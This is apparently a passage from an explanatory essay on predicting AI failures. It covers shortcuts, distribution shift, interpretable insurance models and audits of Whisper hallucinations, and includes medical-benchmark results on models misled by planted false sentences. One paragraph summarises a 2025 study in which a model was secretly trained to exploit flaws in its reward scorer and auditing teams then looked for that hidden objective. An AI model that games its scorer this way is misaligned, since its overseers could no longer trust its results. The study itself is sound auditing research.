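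They also tried the method on Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images from several hospitals, some of which show breast cancer. The networks' accuracy at the training hospitals was not correlated with their accuracy at a new one. The best network there averaged 82.5%, compared with 68.4% for ordinary training, but the researchers chose it using correct answers from the new hospital, which a buyer may not have. A small number of these answers can be enough, because accuracy on 1% of the new hospital's images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the rest. A small local test can therefore provide information that more testing at the original hospitals would not.

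### Shortcuts and adversarial examples

The blue doors are a shortcut, a pattern that predicts the answer in the training data but has no lasting connection with it. D'Amour's team describe a well-known case from 2019, in which Winkler and others found that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied heavily on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged to be cancerous. The ink predicted cancer well in the training photographs, but a network meant to help doctors make this judgement will often receive photographs of unmarked skin.

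D'Amour's team distinguish this case from underspecification. The ink carried information from the doctors that the rest of the photograph might lack, so using it raised the held-out score, and every copy of the network would tend to learn to use it. The failure becomes fairly predictable once somebody notices such a shortcut. With underspecification, the shortcut and a sounder pattern give the same held-out score, and which one a copy learns depends on chance. The team therefore expect that engineers can often remove this kind of shortcut without lowering the held-out score.

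Later experiments suggest that reducing a model's reliance on a shortcut often makes it less accurate when the shortcut is absent. In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), a text classifier was right 87% of the time when a cue about an actor agreed with the correct answer, 76% without the cue, and 57% when the cue pointed to the wrong answer. A different training method narrowed the range to between 67% and 73%, but lowered accuracy without the cue to 72%. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for two models that answer questions about images, Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Training on more examples of shortcuts made them more accurate on images with shortcuts and less accurate on images without them.

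Shortcuts also persist in recent medical systems. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) tested SlideChat, which answers multiple-choice questions about tissue slides. Its accuracy did not measurably change when the researchers removed the slide or replaced it with the wrong one, so its score on this test is weak evidence of how well it reads slides.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. In the 2010s, researchers found that changes too small for a person to notice could make image networks mislabel photographs. D'Amour's team later analysed simplified networks that differed only in their random weights and had equal test scores. A small shift in the inputs, calculated to harm one network, tripled its error but barely affected another, so this weakness also varied between networks. Teney and his co-authors treat adversarial examples as an extreme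 form of distribution shift. Such precise changes are unlikely to happen by accident, so they matter mainly where somebody has a motive to cheat, as a dishonest claimant might. An attacker may not need to calculate anything to fool today's language models, because a false sentence in plain English can be enough.

### When the ordinary score is a good guide

In other experiments, held-out accuracy was a better guide to accuracy on new data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models and compared their held-out accuracy with their accuracy on data from a different source. On most of the datasets, the results fell close to a line after the researchers stretched the scale near 0% and 100%. The line accounted for 98% of the variation between models on satellite images from later years, and for more than 99% on several new versions of a standard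 set of small photographs. The models usually lost accuracy on the new data, but the  size of the loss could be predicted from the line. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the same line.

Larger networks and broader training data also help. D'Amour's team tested 30 copies of BiT, a bigger network pretrained on a much larger image collection.

| | ResNet-50 | BiT |
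|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the ordinary test | 75.9% | 86.2% |
| Accuracy on pixelated photographs | 19.7% | 55.5% |
| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9% | 52.0% |
| Disagreement between two copies on ObjectNet | 51% | 25% |

BiT made fewer errors under shift, and its copies agreed more often. But their accuracy still varied about five times as much on ObjectNet as on ordinary photographs of the same kinds of objects.

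These results are compatible with underspecification. Miller's models ranged from simple older methods to strong modern networks, while D'Amour's copies were nearly tied. A test can show that a network with 90% accuracy will probably do better on new data than one with 60%, and still be useless for choosing between two that both score 86.2%. Hospitals comparing products from competent suppliers often have to choose between nearly equal scores. The line also relates one average to another, so it doesn't identify which cases a network will get wrong.

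Sometimes a network's accuracy on familiar data does not predict its accuracy on new data. On the tissue images from Camelyon17, Miller's team found that networks with 95% accuracy at the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new one. Hospitals stain and scan tissue differently, and some networks handled these differences much better than others. Training on artificially altered images reduced this variation but did not eliminate it.

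Such exceptions may be more common than the benchmarks suggest. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most leading datasets lack the kind of shift that makes a shortcut harmful. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched popular datasets for groups of examples where models with better held-out scores did worse. A search like this could find small groups by chance, but some of the groups contained more than half of the shifted test set. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, found the same reversal in several real datasets and argued that earlier researchers had missed it because of their methods.

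Some programs estimate a network's accuracy on new data without the right answers, and engineers might use them to detect these situations. *ODP-Bench* (2025) found that current versions fail when the new data contain groups affected by a strong shortcut, but worked much better on groups without one. A hospital would therefore get its least reliable estimates where the ordinary score is also most misleading.

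### Rewording questions for current language models

Researchers can easily stress-test a language model by rewording its questions. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) did this with MedGemma, Qwen and InternVL, models that answer questions about breast X-rays. Rewording changed their accuracy by between −5.4 and +1.8 percentage points, but it changed 3% to 38% of their answers about breast density. InternVL changed the most answers, yet its accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* similarly found that rewording had no detectable effect on the accuracy of four systems for tissue slides but changed 8% to 23% of their answers. Some of these changes may reflect the variation between identical runs that Rabanser's team measured. Even so, the results suggest that the wording of a question can partly determine which patients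 a system fails.

Small average effects can also hide serious individual ones. In *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026), rewriting clinical terms had little average effect on models from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen and GPT families. But in one exam question, renaming the diagnostic tests disrupted the models' ability to match the question to the answer options.

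The tone of a patient's message can also change a model's advice. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) compared the advice of GPT-4o, DeepSeek, MedGemma, Llama and Qwen with that of physicians. In one case, all five models advised that a patient needed no further medical resources, then reversed this when the researchers rewrote the message in a more uncertain tone. In another, the uncertain version led four of the models to stop recommending a visit that the patient needed. The physicians' majority view did not change in either case. The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so they don't show how often this happens, but they do show that models from different companies can make the same mistake on the same case.

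A model can also answer consistently and be wrong. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) tested a small model, Gemma 2, on 200 medical exam questions, each asked in five styles. The model chose the same wrong answer every time on 77 of them. Exam questions may also overstate how well models would do in a clinic, where patients don't supply a list of possible answers. *Green Shielding* (2026) found that hiding the answer options reduced the accuracy of GPT-4.1-mini by 22.2% on one set of medical questions and 3.9% on another.

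In the largest of these experiments, *MedMisBench*, Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested how models answer medical questions that come with false information. They took 10,932 questions and added to each one a false but plausible sentence supporting a wrong answer. The models were versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemma 4, Qwen3.6 and MedGemma.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro (high reasoning) | GPT-5.4 (medium reasoning) |
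|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the original questions | 83.5% | 81.3% |
| Accuracy with one false sentence | 29.9% | 53.0% |
| Share of originally correct answers that became wrong | 65.0% | 36.1% |

A buyer who looked only at the original scores would have slightly preferred Gemini. With more reasoning, GPT-5.4 became a little more resistant to the false sentences, but the share of correct answers that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost rose from 37.5% to 54.0%.

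On average, the models lost 18.5% of their correct answers when the false sentence appeared as a patient's belief, but 69.5% when it appeared to come from an authority such as a guideline or a discharge note. In Marta Silva's case, the false statement about earlier neck pain reached the risk network in her doctor's notes.

Some of the lost answers may have been defensible, because the clinicians, clinical students and researchers who reviewed 89 of the test items judged the added sentence clearly false in only 73% of them. But ambiguity doesn't explain the worst results. Across all 89 items, the reviewers found that 38% of the models' responses were wrong, relied on the false sentence and could cause serious harm. The share was higher, at 45%, among the items with a clearly false sentence.

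The models did much better when the researchers supplied a true statement for the right answer and false ones for all the others. Average accuracy was 70.5%, compared with 71.1% on the original questions. The models still lost 18.7% of their originally correct answers, but gains on other questions nearly made up for the losses. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning lost only 4.2%, while MedGemma, which specialises in medicine, lost 52.0%.

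These percentages estimate how often a model errs on a certain kind of difficult case. They are not failure rates in use, which also depend on how common such cases are. Suppose GPT-5.4 would get 100,000 files right if they contained no false statements. If one file in 1,000 contains a false statement as persuasive as those in the experiment, the model will get about 36 files wrong. If one in 20 does, it will get about 1,800 wrong. Zhou's team also wrote each sentence to support a particular wrong answer, whereas many accidental errors in medical notes have no bearing on the decision. To estimate how common such cases are at Silva's insurer, somebody would have to compare a sample of its transcripts with the original recordings and count the errors relevant to the decision.

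## Whether readable models and explanations make failures easier to foresee

Testers learn about a model only from the cases they try. If Silva's insurer could instead read its risk model as a list of rules, it might spot a bad rule before it harmed a customer. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about how often this would work and how much less accurate a readable model would be.

### The case for readable models

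Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for models that people can read, rather than opaque models with explanations added later. She offers a three-rule model as an alternative to COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. The model predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and anyone with more than three earlier offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as COMPAS.

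A program called CORELS found the rules by searching for the list that minimises

(share of training cases it gets wrong) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ, the penalty for each added rule, is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if the rule lowers the error rate by at least one percentage point. Short lists are also less likely to fail unnoticed because they need fewer entries, any of which could be mistyped. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

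Rudin calls it a myth that accurate models must be complex. Her argument is strongest for tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or number of past claims. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading the models to find errors in the data and then correcting those errors.

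A well-known medical case shows how reading a model can reveal a failure in advance. Models trained on hospital records learned that pneumonia patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the scores to decide whom to send home would have put these patients in danger. Caruana and colleagues, who described the case in 2015, preferred a model in which doctors could see the weight given to asthma and change it. Doctors could then foresee what would trigger the failure, what form it would take and what harm it would likely do. They could do this because they already knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and they might have missed an odd weight on an unfamiliar blood test.

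### The case for relying on tests

Some philosophers reply that medicine has always depended on treatments nobody could explain. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies because of a clear and plausible theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials proved the theory wrong. These philosophers want hospitals to test each system on the exact task it will perform and compare it with the alternatives. They see no reason to prefer a readable model if it misses more cancers.

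They also interpret the asthma case differently, arguing that the model correctly predicted who would die under existing care and that the danger lay in using it for a decision it hadn't been tested on. A readable model could even encourage this error, because people may mistake a visible association for a cause.

In *Against Interpretability*, Krishnan (2020) argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning for algorithms, though she does not recommend abandoning the concept. People usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justifying a decision or avoiding discrimination, and they may have other ways to get that. For example, an insurer can check for discrimination by comparing how often its model wrongly refuses men and women. Krishnan compares tracing a network's calculations to asking people for their reasons and being told "how their neurons are firing"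 (quoted in Pedeferri's 2021 summary of the paper).

The comparison with medicine is weak because aspirin's chemistry stays the same after a trial, while a software company can retrain its network every month. D'Amour's team showed that copies of a network with equal scores can fail on different cases. Relying on tests therefore requires new tests after each change, on data from the place where people will use the network.

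### Accuracy on insurance data

Motor insurance is a good test of Rudin's claim, because insurers have long used a readable method, the generalized linear model (GLM). To predict how many claims a driver will make in a year, a typical GLM multiplies a base rate by one factor for each detail about the driver or car. With a base rate of 0.10, a factor of 1.5 for young drivers and a factor of 0.8 for small cars, the model predicts 0.12 claims a year for a young driver of a small car. Boosted trees, a common alternative, add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. A person can read a single tree but can't follow how a thousand of them combine to produce a prediction.

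Actuaries compare these models by their Poisson deviance,

D = (2/n) × Σ [y ln(y/μ) − (y − μ)]

where n is the number of policies, y is a driver's actual number of claims, and μ is the prediction. The first term counts as zero when y is zero, and a lower total is better. If the model predicts 0.1 claims, a driver with no claims adds 0.2 to the sum (after doubling), and a driver with one claim adds about 2.8.

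In *Neural networks for insurance pricing with frequency and severity data*, Holvoet, Antonio and Henckaerts (2023) tested such models on data from four countries. They split each dataset into six parts and tested them on each part in turn. The table shows the average deviance over the six tests.

| | GLM | Boosted trees | Neural network | Boosted trees adjusted by a network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
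| Australia | 0.3745 | 0.3740 | 0.3755 | 0.3726 |
| Belgium | 0.5319 | 0.5300 | 0.5327 | 0.5288 |
| France | 0.2443 | 0.2407 | 0.2407 | 0.2394 |
| Norway | 0.2701 | 0.2701 | 0.2718 | 0.2701 |

The ordinary neural network beat the GLM only in France. The combination in the last column did best in three countries, beating the GLM by 0.5% to 2%. It had no advantage in Norway, where the data included only four details about each driver.

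These percentages make the differences look smaller than they are, because accidents are mostly luck, which no model can predict. A fairer comparison measures how much each model improves on one that gives every driver the same prediction. *Tree-like Pairwise Interaction Networks* (2025) provides the figures needed for this, using a differently prepared version of the French data. The deviance was 0.25445 with identical predictions, 0.24102 with a GLM and 0.23667 with the best model. The GLM therefore achieved only about three quarters of the best model's improvement, a shortfall that is costly for an insurer competing on price.

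But the most accurate model on these data, though more complex than a simple GLM, was still partly readable. It adds up 45 terms that each depend on one or two details, so an actuary can plot them one by one. It outperformed two more opaque networks based on the transformer, the design behind most language models.

Krúpová, Rachdi and Guibert (2025), in *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance*, found even smaller differences in data from ADDACTIS, the company where two of them work. For claim frequency, a GLM had a deviance of 0.3339, boosted trees 0.3338, and a readable form of boosting 0.3337. The researchers used the readable boosting model to help build the GLM, choosing its details and grouping its values. All the models, including the readable GLM, failed a formal test of calibration, with the clearest errors among the few drivers with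 the highest predicted claim rates.

Averages can also hide how erratic a model is. When Holvoet's team predicted the size of French claims, the ordinary neural network was the best of seven models on one of the six parts of the data and the worst on another, where its deviance was 22% higher than the GLM's. An insurer that had tested the network only on the part where it did best would have had no warning of this. All these comparisons used test data from the same source as the training data, so they are better evidence of how much accuracy readable models lose than of how much readability helps under a distribution shift.

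### A network with a readable core

LocalGLMnet, a method by Richman and Wüthrich that Krúpová's team also tested, tries to keep the form of a GLM while using a neural network to set its coefficients. In a GLM, the coefficient β for each detail x is the same for every driver. In LocalGLMnet, the network calculates a separate set of coefficients for each driver:

ln μ = β₀ + β₁(x) × x₁ + β₂(x) × x₂ + … 

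Suppose x₁ is the car's age, and the car is five years old. For a 50-year-old driver, the network might assign a coefficient of 0.04, which multiplies the predicted claim rate by e^0.2, or 1.22. For a 19-year-old with the same car, it might assign 0.10, which multiplies the rate by 1.65. Both drivers can see how much the car's age contributed to their price, but not why the network assigned them different coefficients, so an unforeseen failure can still arise when the network sets the coefficients. On the ADDACTIS data, LocalGLMnet's deviance for claim frequency was 0.3345, slightly worse than the GLM's.

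Another approach is to train an opaque model and then fit a GLM that imitates it. Holvoet's team did this for their combined model, and on the French data the imitation was more accurate than a GLM built in the usual way. For a low-risk driver, the imitation predicted 0.020 claims a year and the original model predicted 0.021. For a 72-year-old in Corsica with a poor claims record, the imitation predicted 0.361 and the original predicted 0.519. An actuary who read only the imitation would have underestimated the original's prediction for this driver by 30%, and prices for such customers are the most likely to cause disputes.

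### Explanations added afterwards

A saliency map is a picture that shows which pixels most affected a network's output. The simplest version colours the pixels with the largest gradients, where a slight change would alter the output most. If the insurer's photograph network estimates $1,500 for a dented door, the map might highlight the dent, but it would not show whether the network treated it as damage or as a shadow. Rudin shows a photograph of a dog for which the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same.

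SHAP, a method for dividing a prediction among the details that produced it, uses a formula from game theory. The program reveals the details of a case one at a time and records how much each one changes the average prediction. Because the result depends on the order, it averages over every order:

ψⱼ = average of [v(earlier details and j) − v(earlier details)]

Here v is the model's average output when only the listed details are fixed, and ψⱼ is the share credited to detail j. Suppose the insurer's risk score averages 0.20 over all claims, 0.40 for claims with earlier neck pain, 0.30 for claims from low-speed crashes, and 0.70 for claims with both. If the neck pain is fixed first, it adds 0.20 and the low speed then adds 0.30. In the other order, the low speed adds 0.10 and the neck pain then adds 0.40. SHAP averages the two orders, crediting 0.30 to the neck pain and 0.20 to the low speed,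 which together make up the increase from 0.20 to 0.70.

The arithmetic is exact, but it doesn't show that part of the score arises only when both details are present. With nine details, there are 502 possible combinations of two or more, but SHAP still gives only nine numbers. Krúpová's team showed that SHAP exactly recovers the contributions in a model that simply adds up separate effects, though such models need SHAP least. For boosted trees and LocalGLMnet, some contributions involved up to eight details at once, and the usual SHAP values could give a misleading ranking of the details' importance.

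An explanation can also match a model's outputs without matching how the model produces them. Rudin discusses how the news organisation ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race after approximating it with a simpler model that used race. But COMPAS may have produced similar scores from age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps reflect what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculated the maps. Maps that reflect the learning should change when it is destroyed. Those from the simple method described above did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed much the same when the researchers randomised the higher layers. These maps mainly traced the edges of objects, so they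 would have looked convincing even for a useless network.

A method can pass this check and still be bad at finding unknown faults. The most relevant test for foresight is in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), in which Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on planted shortcuts, then looked for the shortcuts with several types of explanation. The methods were ineffective when the user did not already know what to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some methods also suggested a shortcut that the network did not use.

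### Whether people catch more errors

Even a faithful explanation helps only if someone notices what is wrong. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices in New York with the help of a model. Some participants saw how the model calculated its price, and others saw only the result. Those who saw how a simple model worked were better at predicting its estimates. But seeing a model's calculation made participants worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information.

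Jabbour and colleagues found a similar problem among 457 clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw maps of the parts of the X-ray the model had used, accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the difference could have been due to chance.

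These experiments tested people who had to judge one case after another, often quickly. The doctors in the asthma case had time to study a whole model before anyone used it. Readability may therefore help reviewers before a model's release more than it helps busy claims handlers, who are also subject to automation bias.

### Looking inside large networks

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, traced how groups of internal signals influenced one another in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model tended to decline to answer by default, but this tendency weakened when it recognised a name. This may explain why it sometimes invents facts about people it has heard of but knows little about. The finding also identifies a kind of input that is likely to cause errors, which is a step towards foreseeing them. However, the researchers reported that their method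 gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) came closer to testing prediction. Marks and colleagues secretly trained a model to exploit known flaws in the program that scored its answers, then asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. Three succeeded, using a mixture of internal analysis, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which had no access to the weights or training data, failed. This shows that such access can help investigators find a serious flaw before release. But the teams knew there was a flaw to find, and the successful ones did not rely on internal analysis alone.

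Some methods monitor a network's internal signals while it runs, for instance to detect hallucinations in speech recognition. They can flag an output that may be wrong, which is useful even if nobody could have predicted which recording would cause the error.

### Foreseeing, contesting and repairing

In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity matters in medicine because it can make it harder to ensure that a model works in new settings, and harder for clinicians and machines to make good decisions together. Rudin and her critics all want accurate systems, and the critics also want to know under what conditions a system fails, but they disagree about whether a person reading a model will notice faults that a well-designed test would miss.

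The asthma case shows that a readable model can make failures easier to foresee. So does COMPAS, since a judge could have noticed from the formula that the crime was missing. In both cases, though, the reader needed outside knowledge to recognise the fault. A readable model can also fail under a distribution shift. A GLM fitted to car accident claims may apply the same factors to electric scooters, and only an actuary who is already thinking about scooters will notice that a scooter factor is missing.

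Readability has a clearer advantage when a customer wants to contest a decision. If Silva could see from a readable risk model that "earlier neck pain" had added 0.45 to her score, she would know which statement to dispute and could ask for the recording. An accurate SHAP explanation could help her in the same way, but a high accuracy figure would not. Neither the readable model nor the SHAP explanation would have let the insurer foresee that its speech network would confuse *sem* with *com*.

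A readable model is also easier to repair, because an actuary who corrects one factor in a generalized linear model can compare all the others before and after the change.

The insurer has more freedom to choose between the two approaches for some parts of Silva's claim than for others. It could probably replace its risk network with a readable model while losing little accuracy, because most of the file can be put into a table. Rudin believes that designers can also make image networks partly readable, but nobody can write a short list of rules that turns a doctor's speech into text. She proposes that companies selling opaque models for high-stakes decisions should at least have to report how accurate readable alternatives are. Her critics could accept this proposal, since it would require the kind of comparative testing they recommend.

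## Audits of speech recognition and machine translation

Nobody could have predicted from the weights of the insurer's speech network that it would write *com* when Silva's doctor said *sem*. But anyone with the recording can check the transcript, so auditors can play thousands of recordings to a network and count its mistakes. They can check translations the same way if they know both languages. These audits have found failures that surprised many users, such as transcripts containing whole sentences that no speaker said. Some of these failures follow patterns that are now well known.

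Most of the speech audits discussed here concern Whisper, a network that OpenAI released in 2022 for anyone to download. It covers 99 languages. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (Zolkepli, 2026) reports that people download one version, large-v3, about 4.6 million times a month, eight times as often as its nearest open rival.

### How a decoder writes a sentence

Whisper has two parts. An encoder turns up to 30 seconds of audio into lists of numbers, and a decoder uses those numbers to write the text. The decoder writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, which depends on both the audio and the tokens already written. In the simplest setting, it writes the most probable token, adds it to the text so far, and repeats until the most probable token is a special one that ends the text. The probability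 of a whole transcript y₁, y₂, …, y_T for the audio x is therefore

P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | y₁, x) × … × P(y_T | y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

Many translation networks work the same way, with a sentence in another language in place of the audio.

The dependence on earlier tokens usually helps. If a cough covers the end of *cervical*, the decoder can complete the word from its beginning and the word *dor* before it. But the decoder can also continue a sentence when the audio contains no speech. Suppose the recording is only the hum of a fan, and the decoder gives "thanks" a probability of 0.2, more than any other token. Once it has written "thanks", the hum hardly affects the next words, "for" and "watching", which each get a probability of 0.95 because they so often came next in the training data.

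*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) attributes Whisper's hallucinations to its training data. The model was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio whose transcripts nobody had curated by hand, so music or silence could be paired with unrelated text.

Whisper's safeguard against invented text can miss fluent phrases. The decoder estimates the probability that a segment contains no speech. By default, Whisper discards the text if this probability is above 0.6 and the average logarithm of the token probabilities is below −1. In the example, the average is (ln 0.2 + ln 0.95 + ln 0.95)/3, or about −0.57, so Whisper keeps "thanks for watching" however high the no-speech probability is. The single word "thanks" would have scored about −1.6, so Whisper would have discarded it if the no-speech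 probability was above 0.6. A stock phrase can pass more easily than a single word because its predictable later words raise the average.

Other designs are less prone to transcribing noise as speech. In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) played 8,732 short clips of city noise to Whisper large-v3 and to Conformer-CTC, a network that labels each slice of audio and can mark a slice as blank. Whisper produced output for 99.97% of the clips and Conformer-CTC for 13.52%.

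### What average scores leave out

Engineers usually judge speech networks by their word error rate,

(S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of wrong words, D the number of missing words, I the number of added words, and N the number of words the speaker said. For a clip of silence, N is zero and the formula has no value, so a test that relies on it has to leave such clips out.

Even when a network invents text during a test, the result may barely change. Suppose a test has 1,000 clips of ten words each, and a network has a word error rate of 3.5%. If the network also adds an invented five-word sentence to 1% of the clips, the rate rises only to 4%. Writing the Portuguese *com* ("with") for *sem* ("without") adds a hundredth of a percentage point, as much as writing "um" for "uh".

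A few bad clips can also make the average error rate misleadingly high. Decoders sometimes get stuck in loops, repeating the same words. One Malay version of Whisper had a word error rate of 60.7% on real Malaysian speech, but when Zolkepli removed the roughly 1% of clips with loops, the rate fell to 33.9%. A buyer who saw only the first figure would think the network was bad at Malay in general, when much of the error came from those few clips.

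The measured failure rate depends even more on the choice of recordings. Zolkepli searched several collections for clips in which Whisper large-v3 repeated a token at least six times or wrote words where a separate program detected no voice. He found such failures in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, which consists of unedited YouTube sound; 0.41% of clips from GigaSpeech, which consists of podcasts and YouTube videos cut down to the parts where people speak; and 0.01% of clips from a collection of carefully read speech. A held-out test from either of the last two collections would have given almost no indication of how often Whisper fails when a doctor leaves the microphone on.

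Translation scores have a similar weakness. The most common one, BLEU, compares a translation with a human reference. It counts the share of the translation's single words, pairs, triples and runs of four that also appear in the reference, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares (with a penalty for translations that are too short). Suppose the reference is "the patient arrived today without previous neck pain", and a network writes "with" instead of "without". The shares are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 1/5, and the score is

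(7/8 × 5/7 × 3/6 × 1/5)^(1/4) = 0.5

or 50 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. Google's guide to BLEU scores places 50 on the border between "high quality" and "very high quality". The accurate translation "today the patient came in with no earlier neck pain" shares no run of three words with the reference, so its score would be zero. Researchers normally calculate BLEU over thousands of sentences, which makes it more useful for comparing systems, but then one reversed diagnosis has almost no effect on it.

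### What Whisper writes when nobody speaks

The best-known audit is *Careless Whisper* (2024), in which Koenecke, Choi and colleagues tested Whisper on more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, which has recordings of people with and without aphasia. Aphasia is a language disorder, often caused by a stroke, that can cause long pauses between words. According to Zolkepli, about 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. Of these additions, 38% were harmful because they described violence, made up associations or implied false authority. In one recording, a speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, and Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings. Such additions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

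Comparing transcripts with speech can involve judgement. Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* by using only sounds without speech, so that any words were wrong. They played 301,317 clips to Whisper large-v3, which wrote text for 40.3% of them. Most ordinary recordings consist mainly of speech, so the result does not mean that Whisper invents text in 40% of them.

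The invented text was repetitive. "Thank you" made up 25% of the outputs and "thanks for watching" another 10%, and the ten most common outputs accounted for over half. Others were subtitle credits, which suggests that the training data included video transcripts. But about 40,000 outputs appeared only once, and some outputs were obscene.

The effect of clip length was hard to predict. When Barański's group cut or extended 200 sounds to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52% of the one-second clips, 12% of the ten-second clips and 62% of the 30-second clips. A sound that produced one phrase at its original length usually produced a different one, or none, at another length. The group then added noise before or after 80 spoken recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. They detected loops or known inventions in 0.3% of the transcripts with one second of added noise and in 44.5%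 with 30 seconds.

From these studies, an engineer can predict that long pauses and background noise are likely triggers and that "thank you" is a likely result, but not which pause will produce a sentence about a knife. Knowing one version's failures only partly helps to predict the next version's. Zolkepli found that on clips chosen because large-v3 had looped, a smaller version, turbo, looped only 17% of the time. This fits the finding of D'Amour's team that networks with similar scores can fail on different inputs.

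### Repairs and their side effects

The simplest fixes leave the network unchanged. A voice detector can remove the parts of a recording without speech before Whisper transcribes it, and a filter can then delete repeated text and phrases that Whisper is known to invent. Barański's group tested both on speech with added noise. With neither, the word error rate was 104.8%, which is possible because words that Whisper adds count as errors. A good voice detector alone reduced the rate to 8.0%, the filter alone to 17.1%, and the two together to 6.5%.

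People really do say "thank you", so Barański's group left such common phrases off the filter's list. As a result, the most frequent invented phrase stays in the transcript. Voice detectors also make mistakes. Wang's group reports that one popular detector correctly classified only 61% of the clips in a collection of everyday sounds.

Other researchers have tried to change the decoder itself. Each layer of Whisper's decoder contains 20 attention heads, components that determine how much each earlier token influences the next one. Wang's group switched off one head position at a time and found that three of the 20 contributed most to the invented text. They retrained only these heads, using 105 hours of noise with blank transcripts. When they retrained the whole decoder instead, it wrote text for only 0.01% of the noise clips, which would have ranked it first in a test that used only noise,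 but its word error rate on real speech rose to 100%.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, edit the decoder's internal signals without retraining. They compare the signals for noise clips that produced text with the signals for noise clips that didn't, and find the directions in which the two groups differ most. If h is the list of signals and b is one such direction (with length 1), the program replaces h with

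h − (h · b) b

which removes the part of h that points along b. To protect ordinary speech, it does this only when Whisper already suspects, with a probability of at least 0.05 in the case of large-v3, that nobody is speaking. Aparin's group makes a related change in the encoder, where they adjust a few internal features associated with inventions.

All three groups tested large-v3 on the same 8,732 clips of city noise and on clear recordings of English audiobooks.

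| Repair | Noise clips with text | Word error rate on clear English | Other side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining three heads (Wang and colleagues) | 99.97% → 15.51% | 2.12% → 2.19% | Errors on harder English recordings rose from 4.07% to 4.13% |
| Adjusting encoder features (Aparin and colleagues) | 95.98% → 19.88% | 2.11% → 3.70% | Character errors on a Chinese test rose from 10.5% to 66.2% |
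| Removing decoder directions (Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala) | 76.08% → 2.74% | 4.06% → 6.17% | The share of clear speech clips rejected as silence rose from 0.04% to 2.86% |

The starting rates differ by 24 percentage points for the same network and clips. Wang's group counted any output, even a full stop, while the others counted only output that Whisper's own safeguard did not remove. A hospital comparing two suppliers' published rates could easily mistake such a difference in counting for a difference in quality.

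The repair created a new failure in Chinese. Aparin's group thinks this is because one of the components they added had not learned from Chinese speech. An engineer who checked only English would have approved the repair.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found that an ordinary voice detector reduced the average rate for large-v3 over three collections of noise from 47% to 5.2%, only slightly worse than their own method's 4.1%. The detector rejected none of the audiobook recordings. But audiobook readers speak clearly and rarely pause for long, so these tests give little information about how it would handle the speech of people with aphasia.

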